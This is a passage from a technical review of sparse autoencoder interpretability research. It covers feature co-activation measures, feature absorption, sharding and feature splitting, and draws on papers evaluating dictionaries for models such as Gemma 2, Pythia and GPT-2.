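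Containment is easier to estimate because its accuracy depends on how often the rarer feature fires, not on the product of two small frequencies. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* requires at least 20 firings of each feature (see its appendix). If the rarer feature fires 20 times, never together with the other, the true containment could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. This result rules out nesting but not occasional overlap.

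A dictionary of 65,536 features has 2.1 billion pairs, so a test with a 5% error rate would flag over 100 million unrelated pairs. *MetaSAEs* (2026), which tests a way of training features that are harder to break down into simpler ones, scanned a dictionary of this size for Gemma 2 9B, using 5 million tokens. With 100 active features per token, two features of average frequency would fire together about 12 times by chance, and two features that are each ten times rarer would do so 0.1 times. The paper's confidence intervals are accordingly wide, and the differences in phi between its training settings were small and inconsistent.

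Computation is less of an obstacle than sampling. A token with 100 active features adds to only 4,950 pair counts, so a program can store just the pairs that occur and treat the rest as zero.

Tokens from the same document are not independent observations. If 900 joint firings all come from three long documents that repeat a phrase, they are closer to three observations than to 900. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore treat the document as the unit of sampling, though they still compare activations token by token. They average the products fᵢfⱼ within each document, then across documents, and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole documents at random. Each document counts equally, whatever its length, so the result can differ from a plain average over tokens.

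In their synthetic test, which compared whole dictionaries, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value between 94.5% and 95.5% of the time. Coverage fell far below 95% when a few rare documents had a large effect on the estimate. This is likely to happen with rare features, because a handful of documents may supply most of their firings.

### Features that never fire

A feature that does not fire in the sample has no co-activation to measure. Its phi, its containment in another feature and its Jaccard similarity with another feature that does not fire all become 0/0. Software often reports this as zero. O'Neill and colleagues, for example, add a small constant to the denominator for numerical stability, which would have this effect, though each of their features fired on at least one abstract. In a dictionary with many dead features, pairs that include one would then look like pairs that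 fire separately. Simple matching has the opposite problem, giving two dead features a perfect score of 1 because they agree on every token.

Suvorikova and colleagues mark a sample as invalid if a feature they meant to compare has zero activation throughout. This is the better policy because it prevents a missing value from being counted as evidence of separation.

### The fixed budget of TopK

TopK makes features depend on each other regardless of the text, because when one feature fires, only k − 1 others can fire. If all m features in a dictionary fire equally often, the average phi between pairs must be −1/(m − 1), or about −0.00006 for 16,384 features.

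This average is negligible, but the loss can be uneven because it falls on features whose activations are close to the cutoff. On a token with a lot of content, a weakly responding feature drops out whenever a stronger one appears, so two features may never fire together even though both their encoder rows respond. An analyst can check for this by comparing the encoder's values before the cutoff is applied. If the two features overlap before the cutoff but not after it, competition has separated them.

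*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tests a related assumption, that adding independent content to an input adds features without removing any that were already active. It builds synthetic activations from 70 known directions, records which features fire for each of two directions alone, and compares the union of those sets with the features that fire when both directions are present. In sufficiently wide autoencoders, the features that fired for the combined input came close to the union. Under TopK, however, the assumption must fail once an input already activates the maximum of k features. If each direction alone activates k features and the two sets do not overlap, their union has 2k members. The combined input still activates only k, so the Jaccard similarity between its features and the union cannot exceed 0.5.

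BatchTopK has a budget only during training, across a whole batch, and JumpReLU and L1 autoencoders have none.

### Graphs of co-active features

Researchers can use the pairwise scores to draw a graph whose nodes are features and whose links join features that fire together. O'Neill and colleagues use such a graph to find what they call feature families, each with a general parent feature and several more specific children. Their TopK autoencoders cover 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine learning abstracts.

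The method starts with the features that a language model could describe accurately. For each pair, it calculates a containment by dividing the number of joint firings by the number of firings of one feature, and discards values below 0.1. It then builds a maximum spanning tree, which keeps the strongest links that connect the features without forming a loop. Each link points from the more frequent feature to the less frequent one, and a family is found by following the links down from a feature with no parent. Removing the parents and repeating the procedure, for three rounds in all, reveals smaller families within the larger ones.

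Containment gives two values for each pair of features, but a spanning tree needs a single weight, so anyone repeating the method has to choose between them. For features A and B above, this choice determines whether they are linked, because 0.90 passes the threshold and 0.09 does not.

The families had a median size of five to seven features. Between 23% and 41% of features belonged to a family that a language model could describe accurately as a whole. In the narrowest astrophysics dictionary, with 3,072 features, parents and children fired together 11 times as often as the children did with each other. In the widest machine-learning dictionary, with 9,216 features, the ratio was only 1.2.

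These ratios are weaker evidence of a hierarchy than they appear. The method always makes the more frequent feature the parent, and frequent features fire together with other features more often. A parent that fires ten times as often as each of its children would give a ratio of 10 even if the features were unrelated. The threshold on containment is more informative. The average feature in the 3,072-feature dictionary fires on 0.5% of abstracts, so a containment of 0.1 is about 20 times the level expected by chance, unless the parent is unusually common.

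### Do co-active features lie close together?

Li and colleagues compare co-activation with geometry. Using a Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they count how often features fire together in blocks of text from up to 50,000 documents. They then use a clustering algorithm to group features that tend to fire together, without using their decoder directions. They call these groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. With two lobes, one is active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe splits into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

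They then test in two ways whether features in the same lobe also point in similar directions. First, they cluster the features again by decoder cosine and measure how closely the two groupings agree. Second, they train a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction. Of the five co-occurrence scores, phi gives the best match in both tests. This may be because phi corrects for chance, and unrelated features often fire in the same block.

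The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level found with shuffled labels, and the classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the level found with random directions. Chance cannot explain these results. But they do not show that the association is strong, because with about 16,000 features even a modest association lies many standard deviations from zero.

Features had higher phi with their nearest neighbours by decoder cosine than with random features, and the difference was larger at layer 12 than at layer 0. Close neighbours therefore tend to occur in the same blocks, at least in the middle of this network, but they need not fire on the same tokens. Features for red and blue would produce this result, and so would two duplicate features.

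Later work uses co-activation to look for groups of features with a causal role, as the title of *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) indicates. Co-activation alone cannot establish such a role, because features can fire together just by responding to the same text. Researchers can test for it by changing the activations of a whole group and comparing the effect with that of changing a group of unrelated features that fire equally often.

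*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) builds a separate graph for each feature. The nodes are tokens, and links connect tokens that repeatedly appear near each other when the feature fires. Each graph therefore describes the contexts of one feature, not its relation to other features.

### Decoder and activation similarity do not constrain each other

The tendency that Li and colleagues found does not always have to hold. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity can be 1 while activation similarity is 0, or 0 while activation similarity is 1, even when the autoencoder reconstructs every activation exactly. Two small examples, close to the ones in their proof, are enough to show this.

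For the first, let g be a direction of length one, and let the network's activation be g on half of all tokens and 3g on the rest. Write z for the strength, 1 or 3. Two features both have decoder direction g, and their encoders compute:

f₁ = max(0, (3 − z)/2)

f₂ = max(0, (3z − 3)/2)

When z is 1, f₁ is 1 and f₂ is 0. When z is 3, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 3. The reconstruction is exact on every token, the decoder cosine is 1, and the features never fire together.

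In the second example, g and h are at right angles, and the activation is z(g + h). One feature reads and writes g, and the other reads and writes h. Both fire with strength z on every token, so their activation similarity is 1 although their decoder cosine is 0. The reconstruction is again exact.

Neither measure can therefore replace the other. However, the result shows only that both arrangements are possible. Training tends to remove the second, because merging features that always fire together lowers the training loss, but this reason does not apply to the first.

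### Similarity of effects

Suvorikova and colleagues also relate both measures to what the features do to the model's output. Suppose that moving the activation by a small vector v changes the output by Jv, where J is a matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian. If J is the same for every token, then ablating feature i changes the output by −fᵢJdᵢ. The causal similarity of two features is the cosine between their output changes, taken over all tokens together:

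causal(i, j) = mean of fᵢfⱼ(Jdᵢ · Jdⱼ) / √(mean of fᵢ²‖Jdᵢ‖² × mean of fⱼ²‖Jdⱼ‖²)

Since J and the decoder directions do not vary between tokens, they come out of the averages, which leaves:

causal(i, j) = ρ(i, j) × cos(Jdᵢ, Jdⱼ)

Ablating two features has similar effects to the extent that they are active on the same tokens and the rest of the network turns their decoder directions into similar output changes. The relevant cosine is therefore the one between the transformed directions, which can differ greatly from the cosine in the dictionary. The network can turn orthogonal directions into the same output change, or nearly parallel directions into opposite changes. For example, suppose u and v are orthogonal unit vectors, and two features point along u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v. Their decoder cosine is 0.98, but if u has no effect on the output, only the opposite 0.1v components contribute,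 and the transformed cosine is −1.

The factor ρ also sets an upper limit on causal similarity, so features that never fire together have a causal similarity of zero, even if their decoder directions are identical. Each would have the same effect if it fired, but the definition compares only what the two features contribute to the same inputs.

The aligned features for "the" and for possessives in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* illustrate the difference. In a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but only 7 times together. If every firing had equal strength, their activation similarity would be about 0.05, and their causal similarity could be no higher. Yet adding either direction to the model's activation in 18 prompts where neither feature was active raised the score of the next word "aim", by an average of 0.56 for one and 0.61 for the other. The researchers chose "aim"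 after exploring the features' effects, so the result shows agreement on one output, not on the whole vocabulary. Still, control directions that fired about as often had a clearly weaker effect.

The factorization is exact only if the output depends linearly on the activation. In a real language model, the Jacobian changes from token to token, and ablation can change the activation too much for a linear approximation to be accurate. Suvorikova and colleagues bound the error using second derivatives along the whole path from the original activation to the ablated one. Second derivatives at the starting point alone would not be enough. For example, the function z + Kz³ has slope 1 and zero second derivative at z = 0, but moving from 0 to −1 changes its value by −1 − K, where K can be any size.

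### Four cases

Reading the two measures together separates pairs that either measure alone would group with one another.

| Decoder directions | Firings | What the pair suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Together | Duplicates, or features that jointly cover more than one dimension | Whether the ratio of their activations varies in a meaningful way |
| Aligned | Separate | Sharding, two halves of a split concept, or complete absorption | The text on which each feature fires |
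| Aligned | One nested in the other | A general feature and a more specific one, perhaps with partial absorption | Whether the general feature misses cases it should cover |
| Unaligned | Together | Distinct concepts that occur together, or one concept spread over several directions | Whether either concept occurs without the other |

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* measures how common these patterns are among pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, taken from five collections of autoencoders. It compares some of these pairs with pairs that have a cosine below 0.3 and whose features fire about equally often. A pair counts as duplicate-like if both containments are at least 0.8, nested if the larger is at least 0.8 and the smaller is at most 0.6, and separate if the Jaccard similarity is at most 0.1 and both containments are at most 0.2.

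| Firings | Aligned pairs | Unaligned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-like | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| Separate | 21.5% | 80.0% |
| Nested | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Partial overlap | 33.3% | 16.7% |

Aligned features are thus much more likely than unaligned ones to fire together, but no single pattern accounts for most of them, and a third fall between the categories. A pair like A and B above would count as nested. Its Jaccard similarity of 0.09 would meet the first condition for separate pairs, but the pair would fail the condition on containment.

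It is not obvious why training would keep pairs of aligned features that fire together. Exact duplicates, with the same encoder and the same decoder direction, do not lower the L1 penalty, because two activations of f/2 add as much to it as one of f. Under TopK or a penalty on the number of active features, they are worse than a single feature because they count as two. L1 therefore neither encourages nor discourages exact duplicates, while the other two discourage them.

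Unlike exact duplicates, two near-duplicate features with slightly different directions and encoders can reproduce variation that one feature would miss. The label "duplicate-like" also describes only how the features fire. Directions that barely pass the 0.7 threshold are far from identical, so the features may represent different content.

**Aligned and separate.** This pattern fits sharding, but most unaligned pairs also fire separately, so separate firing alone is weak evidence. When *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* also required clearly different encoder directions in another search, only 2.6% to 3.8% of the aligned pairs qualified, depending on how many features were active per token.

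The text on which the features fire can help distinguish these possibilities. In Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "they" and another on "he" or "she". Their decoder cosine is 0.76, and they shared no firings in a fresh sample, which suggests a split between plural and singular pronouns. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged the contexts of all the separate aligned pairs twice. It consistently found two subclasses of one category in 15.8% of them, compared with 3.3% of unaligned control pairs. For about half of the aligned pairs, there was too little evidence to judge.

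Complete absorption produces the same firings as sharding, so counting firings cannot distinguish the two. In the model of complete absorption that Suvorikova and colleagues analyse, the general and specific features have an activation similarity of exactly zero. The absorbed colour feature and merged red also have zero similarity, even though everything red is coloured. To recognise absorption, an analyst has to notice that the text on which merged red fires also contains what the colour feature stands for.

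**Aligned and nested.** Nesting is about 13 times as common among aligned pairs as among unaligned ones, so it is more distinctive of aligned pairs than separation is. It suggests that one feature is general and still fires in most of the cases where the specific one does. If the general feature doesn't fire in the rest, absorption may be partial, or the specific feature may be firing in error. Here too, an analyst has to read the text to tell which.

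**Unaligned and firing together.** In the unmerged dictionary, the colour and red features are unaligned but fire together. Merging two features that always fire with equal strength lowers the L1 penalty by 29% if they are at right angles, but by only 2.5% if their cosine is 0.9. The L1 penalty is therefore much better at removing unaligned features that always fire together than at removing near-duplicates.

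Frequent co-occurrence can also prevent the autoencoder from learning separate directions. In synthetic data with n underlying directions, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) finds that its training method recovers them reliably only when their co-occurrence stays below about 1/√n, or 0.06 for the 256 directions in its test. Two concepts that nearly always occur together may therefore share one feature, and comparing pairs of features would not reveal this.

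## The view that near-parallel features are a defect

Many researchers treat close decoder directions as a fault in the dictionary. They want each concept to have exactly one feature, and they point out that the training loss does not stop several features from writing the same direction. Their evidence is mainly about absorption and sharding, two patterns that make a feature miss cases its description appears to cover.

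### One feature for each concept

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* derives the ideal of one feature per concept from attribution, which explains a model's output by listing the features that contributed to it. If two concepts share a feature, the list does not show which of them mattered. If one concept has several features, its contribution is listed under different features for different inputs. Suppose colour matters on 1,000 tokens and ten features each cover 100 of them. Each feature then looks a tenth as important as colour is.

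Other papers raise further objections. Jin and colleagues argue that a dictionary full of variations on known concepts has less room for new ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the general concept may be the one that affects the network's behaviour. If commas and question marks have features but punctuation does not, an analyst has no single feature to test or switch off for punctuation as a whole.

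Merging two features that write the same direction on separate tokens does not lower the training loss, so the loss does not prevent repeated directions. Some training schemes also penalize features that never fire. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* suggests that these schemes may even favour such pairs, because an idle feature can become active by taking over some of a working feature's tokens.

*Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) makes the opposite claim, that reconstruction combined with L1 discourages redundant features because they are wasteful. This is true of features that always fire together but have different directions. However, L1 neither encourages nor discourages exact copies.

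The loss therefore permits copies, but that alone does not produce many of them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* also trained 105 autoencoders on synthetic data built from known concepts. Of their 18.6 million pairs of working features, only 81 had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more. Aligned pairs are far more common in many of the autoencoders trained on language model activations, so something about those activations probably helps to align decoder directions.

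### How a hierarchy produces absorption

One candidate is hierarchy, where a specific concept never occurs without a more general one. *A is for Absorption*, begun in 2024, shows in a toy model that hierarchy is enough to distort a dictionary. The researchers gave four concepts orthogonal directions in a 50-dimensional space. One concept was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each, always at strength 1. When they occurred independently, an L1 autoencoder with four features recovered all four concepts.

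The researchers then made one change, so that a rare concept occurred only when the common one was present, though still in 5% of inputs. The common concept's feature kept its decoder direction but stopped firing whenever the rare concept was present. The rare concept's feature instead contributed the sum of both concepts' directions to the reconstruction.

The paper's proof shows why training moves this way. Let g be the direction of the general concept and s that of the specific one, and let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (complete absorption):

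| | Encoder row | Decoder vector | Activation on g | Activation on g + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General feature | g − δs | g | 1 | 1 − δ |
| Specific feature | s | s + δg | 0 | 1 |

When both concepts are present, the output is (1 − δ)g + s + δg = g + s, so the reconstruction is exact for every δ. The total activation is 2 − δ, so the L1 penalty falls as δ increases, until absorption is complete at δ = 1.

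The proof doesn't require decoder directions to have length one. With that requirement, the total falls from 2 to 1.41, as in the colour example, instead of to 1. It still decreases throughout, so the conclusion still holds.

Absorption is often partial. When the general concept's strength varies, a merged direction cannot reproduce every ratio of general to specific, so the general feature fires weakly to make up the difference. In one test, it fired at 0.22 when both concepts had strength 1, and not at all when the general concept's strength fell to 0.75. Absorption also does not require a strict hierarchy. When the specific concept occurred alone 5% of the time, the general feature still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 when the specific concept was present. Autoencoders trained with BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty, also showed absorption.

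### Detecting absorption in a language model

To look for absorption in a real network, the researchers needed a general concept whose presence they could check on every token, so they chose the first letter of a word. Their prompts gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word to complete in the same way. They applied Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 features to the activation at the new word.

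For each letter they also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in activation space that best separates words with that letter from those without it. The probe shows what information the activation contains, independent of the autoencoder. They took the feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe as the feature for that letter. No autoencoder's letter features classified words as well as the probes did. Letter features in the sparsest autoencoders were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while those in the least sparse caught more words but also fired on words without the letter.

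A feature can miss a case that another feature covers. In a layer 3 autoencoder, feature 6510 fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", where feature 1085 fires instead. Feature 1085 responds to variants of "short", and its decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe direction.

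Two ablations tested whether the network uses this contribution. The first set feature 1085 to zero, which lowered the correct letter's score, relative to the average of the other letters, far more than ablating any other feature did. The second removed the probe direction from the feature's decoder vector before repeating the ablation, and the large effect disappeared. The information that "short" starts with S therefore passed through a feature that appears to be about one word.

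The paper turns this case into a measure with four steps:

1. Find every feature that helps to identify the letter. One autoencoder, for instance, has separate features for capital and lower-case L. A further feature counts if it raises the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these features fires.
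3. For each such word, estimate how much ablating each feature would lower the score of the correct letter.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next feature by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. The researchers found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in wider and in sparser autoencoders, showed no obvious pattern by layer, and varied widely between letters. A wider dictionary has room for a separate letter feature, so a shortage of features cannot be the main cause.

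The measure probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores partial absorption and cases in which several features share the absorbed content. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the network has moved the letter information to a later token. But spelling is unusually favourable to absorption, because every word has a first letter, so any feature for a single word has a general concept to absorb. Other concepts may have lower rates.

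Absorption also does not always make a neighbourhood crowded. In the toy model, the two decoder directions have a cosine of 0.71. Features 6510 and 1085, the best-known example of absorption, have cosines of about 0.6 and 0.12 with the probe. If they share nothing else, their cosine with each other is about 0.07, slightly below what would be expected by chance for a nearest neighbour in a dictionary of that shape. Neighbour density would then miss this example. Absorption makes a neighbourhood crowded only when the general concept makes up a large part of the specific feature's direction.

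### Later measurements of absorption

More recently, Jin and colleagues identified 4,555 absorption pairs in autoencoders with 65,536 features, using 4 million tokens. To compare the two sides of a pair, they summed the squared activations of the general concept on tokens where it occurs alone, then did the same for the part of the specific feature that the general concept does not explain. The median ratio of the first sum to the second was about 82 to 1. A typical pair therefore consists of a common or strong concept and a small exception to it, as in the "short" example, where one word is missing from a large class.

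Suvorikova and colleagues propose measuring absorption as a fraction instead of a yes-or-no count. They compare an autoencoder that keeps the general and specific features apart with one that has absorption. The absorbed fraction is the share of the general feature's energy (its mean squared activation) that falls on inputs where the specific feature takes over. In their idealized model with two features on each side, a method for matching whole dictionaries recovers this fraction exactly. In a full dictionary, the method can match other features instead. It also needs a reference autoencoder without absorption, which may be hard to find if every autoencoder absorbs to some extent.

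Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word for something close to the reverse, the collapse of several specific concepts into one shared direction. Suppose n related concepts are present at once, each the sum of a shared unit direction and its own residual of length α, with all these directions at right angles. With a penalty of λ per active feature, n specific features cost λn and reconstruct the input exactly. A single shared feature costs only λ but leaves an error of α²n. The shared feature is cheaper when:

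λ > α²n / (n − 1)

For α² = 0.25, the threshold is 0.50 with two concepts present and 0.33 with four. With only one present, the shared feature is never favoured.

On synthetic data, the predicted transition was within 15% of the observed one in all 30 settings. That test compared the losses of the two codes directly, so it confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about training. Autoencoders trained with TopK matched the prediction in 12 of 16 settings.

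For Pythia-160m, the researchers took families of words from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and measured how much closer the dictionary's directions lay to a family's general direction than to its members' directions. On held-out families, the results followed the predicted order, with partial correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. The researchers had registered a different test in advance, but it turned out to depend heavily on family size. They developed the new measure on other families and fixed it before the final test.

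Results for absorption in this sense can't be compared with the rates for first letters. Zhang and colleagues themselves distinguish which directions a dictionary contains from whether a feature fires on every case of its concept. A collapse into one shared direction also leaves fewer close neighbours, whereas the kind of absorption seen in the toy model creates them.

### Dominant features and redundant pairs

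Absorption rates describe selected concepts. For evidence about whole dictionaries, the defect view relies mainly on the redundancy counts in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, by Riteng Zhang and Xiaoqian Wang, which cover more than 600 autoencoders. The paper gives extra attention to features that supply a large share of the activation. It defines the dominance of feature i on a token as:

dominance(i) = fᵢ / (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

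A feature's dominance on a token is its share of the total activation, so three features that fire with strengths 6, 3 and 1 have dominance 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The paper averages each feature's dominance over tokens and uses the result to sort a dictionary's features into four equal groups. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten that fire most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation, and in some dictionaries more than 30%. A fault in one of these features therefore affects many explanations. The paper also finds that the most dominant quarter scores slightly worse on interpretability.

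The paper calls a pair of features redundant if their decoder cosine is at least 0.7, and leaves out features that never fire in the sample. Each redundant pair counts as two memberships, one for each feature. The paper divides each quarter's share of these memberships by its share of the working features, so a value of 1 means that redundancy is as common there as elsewhere. The median for the most dominant quarter was 1.64, with a 95% interval of 1.51 to 1.74, and 71.5% of autoencoders had a value above 1. If that quarter holds exactly 25% of the working features, a value of 1.64 means that it has 41% of the memberships and that its features have, on average, about twice as many close neighbours as features outside it.

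This figure describes where redundancy occurs, not how much there is, so a dictionary with ten redundant pairs and one with a million could both have a value of 1.64. In more than a quarter of the autoencoders, the dominant features had no excess. Dominant features also tend to fire more often, so firing frequency may account for some of the difference.

The redundancy also varies across dictionaries. In autoencoders with the standard L1 design, an average of 2.6 of the ten most dominant features (26.1%) belonged to a redundant pair, and the ten formed an average of 4.7 such pairs among themselves. Three features can form at most three pairs, so some dictionaries must have many aligned features in their top ten while others have few or none.

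### Sharding and the determiner pair

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* uses the term sharding for aligned features that have dissimilar encoder directions and fire separately. Its main example is again colour. Instead of one colour feature, an autoencoder might learn several, each tied to a context unrelated to colour, such as a word's grammatical role. Each coloured token activates one of them, so the code is sparse and the reconstruction accurate. An attribution would then be to "colour in this grammatical role" rather than to colour itself.

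A shard is also hard to recognize by comparing dictionaries. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse the case in which one dictionary has a single feature and another splits that feature's firings among n features with the same decoder direction. If the n features carry equal energy, each has an activation similarity of 1/√n with the original. This is 0.5 for four features and 0.1 for a hundred, even though together they reproduce the original exactly.

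*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* uses the determiner pair already mentioned as its worked example. These Pythia-160M features, one for "the" and one for possessives, have a decoder cosine of 0.7405 and an encoder cosine of 0.2066. They come from a TopK autoencoder with 65,536 features, 80 of them active on each token. In the sample, one feature fired 316 times, the other fired 57 times, and they fired together 7 times. That is only 12% of the rarer feature's firings, but it is more than chance would produce, since unrelated features would fire together about 0.7 times if all 192 passages in the sample had the maximum of 128 tokens.

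The researchers used the injection test described earlier to compare how the two features affect the network's output. They wrote 20 short prompts, such as "Her stated" and "The strategy's main", and dropped two on which the possessive feature already fired. At the last token of each remaining prompt, they added one feature's direction or the other's, scaled to 5% of the typical length of the activation there, and let the network continue the text.

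Both directions raised the score of "aim" as the next word by similar amounts, with increases on 15 and 16 of the 18 prompts. The changes also followed a similar pattern across prompts (cosine 0.943). On average, the pair raised the score by 0.472 more than two control features that fire about equally often (95% interval 0.347 to 0.597). The paper concludes that the features fire in different contexts but have much the same effect on the output.

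Of the four firing patterns counted earlier, only separate firing clearly fits this description, and it covers 21.5% of aligned pairs (95% interval 17.6% to 25.6%). Another 15.3% are largely nested (11.5% to 19.3%), 33.3% partly overlap, and 29.9% fire on nearly the same tokens. These last pairs are more plausibly plain duplicates.

The stricter search, which also required dissimilar encoder directions, kept only about 3% of aligned pairs. It still found at least one such pair in 56.3% of the autoencoders with fewer than 50 active features per token, and in 30.4% of the least sparse group.

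### Objections

One reply is that the separate contexts may reflect a real distinction. "The" and "whose" are both determiners, but they mean different things, and a grammar would list them separately. The same is true of "they" and "he" or "she", which also have separate features. In Gemma 2 2B, another pair of features has a decoder cosine of 0.794, but the two almost never fire together. One fires on "is" in "It is set in common time", and the other on "was" in "He was promoted". Both respond to forms of "be", and their directions may differ because "is" and "was" are different forms.

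A researcher can call such a pair sharded only after showing that the context is irrelevant to the concept, and neither cosines nor firing counts can show that. The paper's audit doesn't settle the question, because the language model that judged the contexts could not assess about half of the separate aligned pairs.

The injection test covers only one pair, and much of its result follows from how closely the two directions align. Their decoder cosine is 0.7405, so adding the second direction also moves the activation 74% as far along the first. If the output responded linearly, the first feature's average effect of 0.556 on the score of "aim" would account for about 0.41 of the second's 0.611. The test shows that the component the two directions share affects the output, but it doesn't show that the remaining components have no effect. To test that, a researcher could inject the difference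 between the two directions and look for changes across the whole vocabulary, whereas the paper compares only the score of "aim".

Whether a pair counts as redundant also depends on the threshold. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes redundant features as having nearly identical decoder directions, but at a cosine of 0.7 only 49% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. The determiner pair would not count as redundant at a threshold of 0.75. The paper repeats its comparison of dominance groups at thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9, which tests whether redundant pairs still concentrate among dominant features but does not establish whether a pair at 0.7 is redundant.

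More fundamentally, "one feature per concept" requires a list of concepts. The pair is redundant if the list contains "determiner", but the dictionary is correct if the list instead contains "article" and "possessive". The paper acknowledges that its criteria apply only once someone has fixed the level of detail. *A is for Absorption* likewise does not treat separate features for capital and lower-case L as a problem in themselves, because both are easy to identify and either level of detail may be useful.

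This objection is weaker for absorption. "Words that start with S, except 'short'" is not a natural concept at any level of detail, and the ablations show that the network uses the missing information. The evidence for a defect is therefore stronger for absorption than for sharding, although a measure of crowding is more likely to miss absorption.

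## The view that splitting gives finer resolution

If "article" and "possessive" are both reasonable concepts, a dictionary with separate features for "the" and "whose" may simply be more detailed than one with a single determiner feature. On this view, crowding is a sign of finer resolution. Researchers test this by training dictionaries of several widths on the same network and comparing their features.

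### One base64 feature becomes three

Researchers at Anthropic described feature splitting in a one-layer language model in 2023. One example was base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mostly letters and digits. A dictionary of 512 features had one base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. A dictionary of 4,096 features had three, and one of 16,384 had many more.

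One of the three features fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. Both predicted much the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gave far less weight to digits. The researchers attributed this to the tokenizer, which puts neighbouring digits into a single token, so another digit token is unlikely to come next. The third feature fired on base64 that encodes ordinary text. The strongest examples for the other two contained no such strings.

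The letter and digit features have different effects, each suited to its context, whereas fragments of one concept would have the same effect. Merging the two features would therefore lose a distinction that the network uses. The same is true of features for "the". A narrow dictionary had a feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which predicted words such as "denominator". A wider dictionary had one for "the" in writing about machine learning, which predicted "dataset" and "classifier".

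The researchers also suggested why split features lie close together. Features that fire on full stops in different contexts should all predict a space and a capital letter, which is a reason to expect the network to represent them similarly. They conjectured that the network contains tight clusters of similar directions, and that a narrow dictionary summarizes each cluster with a few broader features. The crowding would then come from the network itself, whereas in the colour example it comes from the pressure for sparsity.

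### Neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a much larger model by examining the neighbours of a few features, using decoder cosine similarity. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco, were close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. Around an immunology feature, one group of neighbours concerned particular diseases and another concerned vaccines and other techniques, while features for legal and social immunity were far from the rest.

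"Scaling Monosemanticity" also reports that a single San Francisco feature in the dictionary of 1 million features split into two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven more specific ones in the dictionary of 34 million. Some features in the wider dictionaries had no such ancestor. For example, both had a group of earthquake features in this neighbourhood, but none of the nearest features in the narrowest dictionary seemed related to earthquakes.

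Whether a concept gets its own feature depends largely on how common it is. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the researchers compared a concept's frequency in text with the chance that a dictionary had a feature for it. The chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The widest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so a concept needed to appear roughly once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance of getting a feature. Even this dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all.

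These results fit the resolution view, but related neighbours are also consistent with the defect view, since the merged colours would form a neighbourhood as orderly as the one around the Golden Gate Bridge. A missing feature is also weak evidence of missing information. As Templeton and colleagues note, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Separating the two views requires checking whether a wide dictionary's features add anything that the narrow one could not already reconstruct.

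### Moving features between dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) check this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* with a method they call stitching. They insert a feature from a wide dictionary, along with its encoder and decoder weights, into a narrow one and measure the reconstruction error again.

Suppose a token's activation is a unit vector g. If the narrow dictionary already reconstructs g, inserting a feature that also writes g brings the reconstruction to 2g and raises the squared error from 0 to 1. If no narrow feature writes g, the same insertion lowers the error from 1 to 0. A fall in error indicates that the feature adds new information, and a rise indicates that it duplicates what the narrow dictionary already has.

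Testing every combination of features would take too long, so the researchers sort the features in the wide dictionary by their highest decoder cosine similarity to any feature in the narrow one. They call a feature novel if this value is below a threshold and a reconstruction feature if it is above. The threshold was 0.7 for their GPT-2 Small dictionaries and 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries. They chose these values after seeing where inserting features stopped reducing the error. This method predicts reasonably well whether inserting a feature will raise or lower the error, though not for every feature.

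The GPT-2 dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 features. The researchers counted 657 novel features in the 1,536-feature dictionary when they compared it with the 768-feature one. One of these fires on "make sure", and its cosine with its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary is only about 0.3. On text where this feature fires, the smaller dictionary's error was 22% higher than elsewhere, while the larger one's was 13% higher. When the researchers compared dictionaries of equal size, 94% of features had a match with a cosine above 0.7, so differences between training runs cannot account for most of the novel features.

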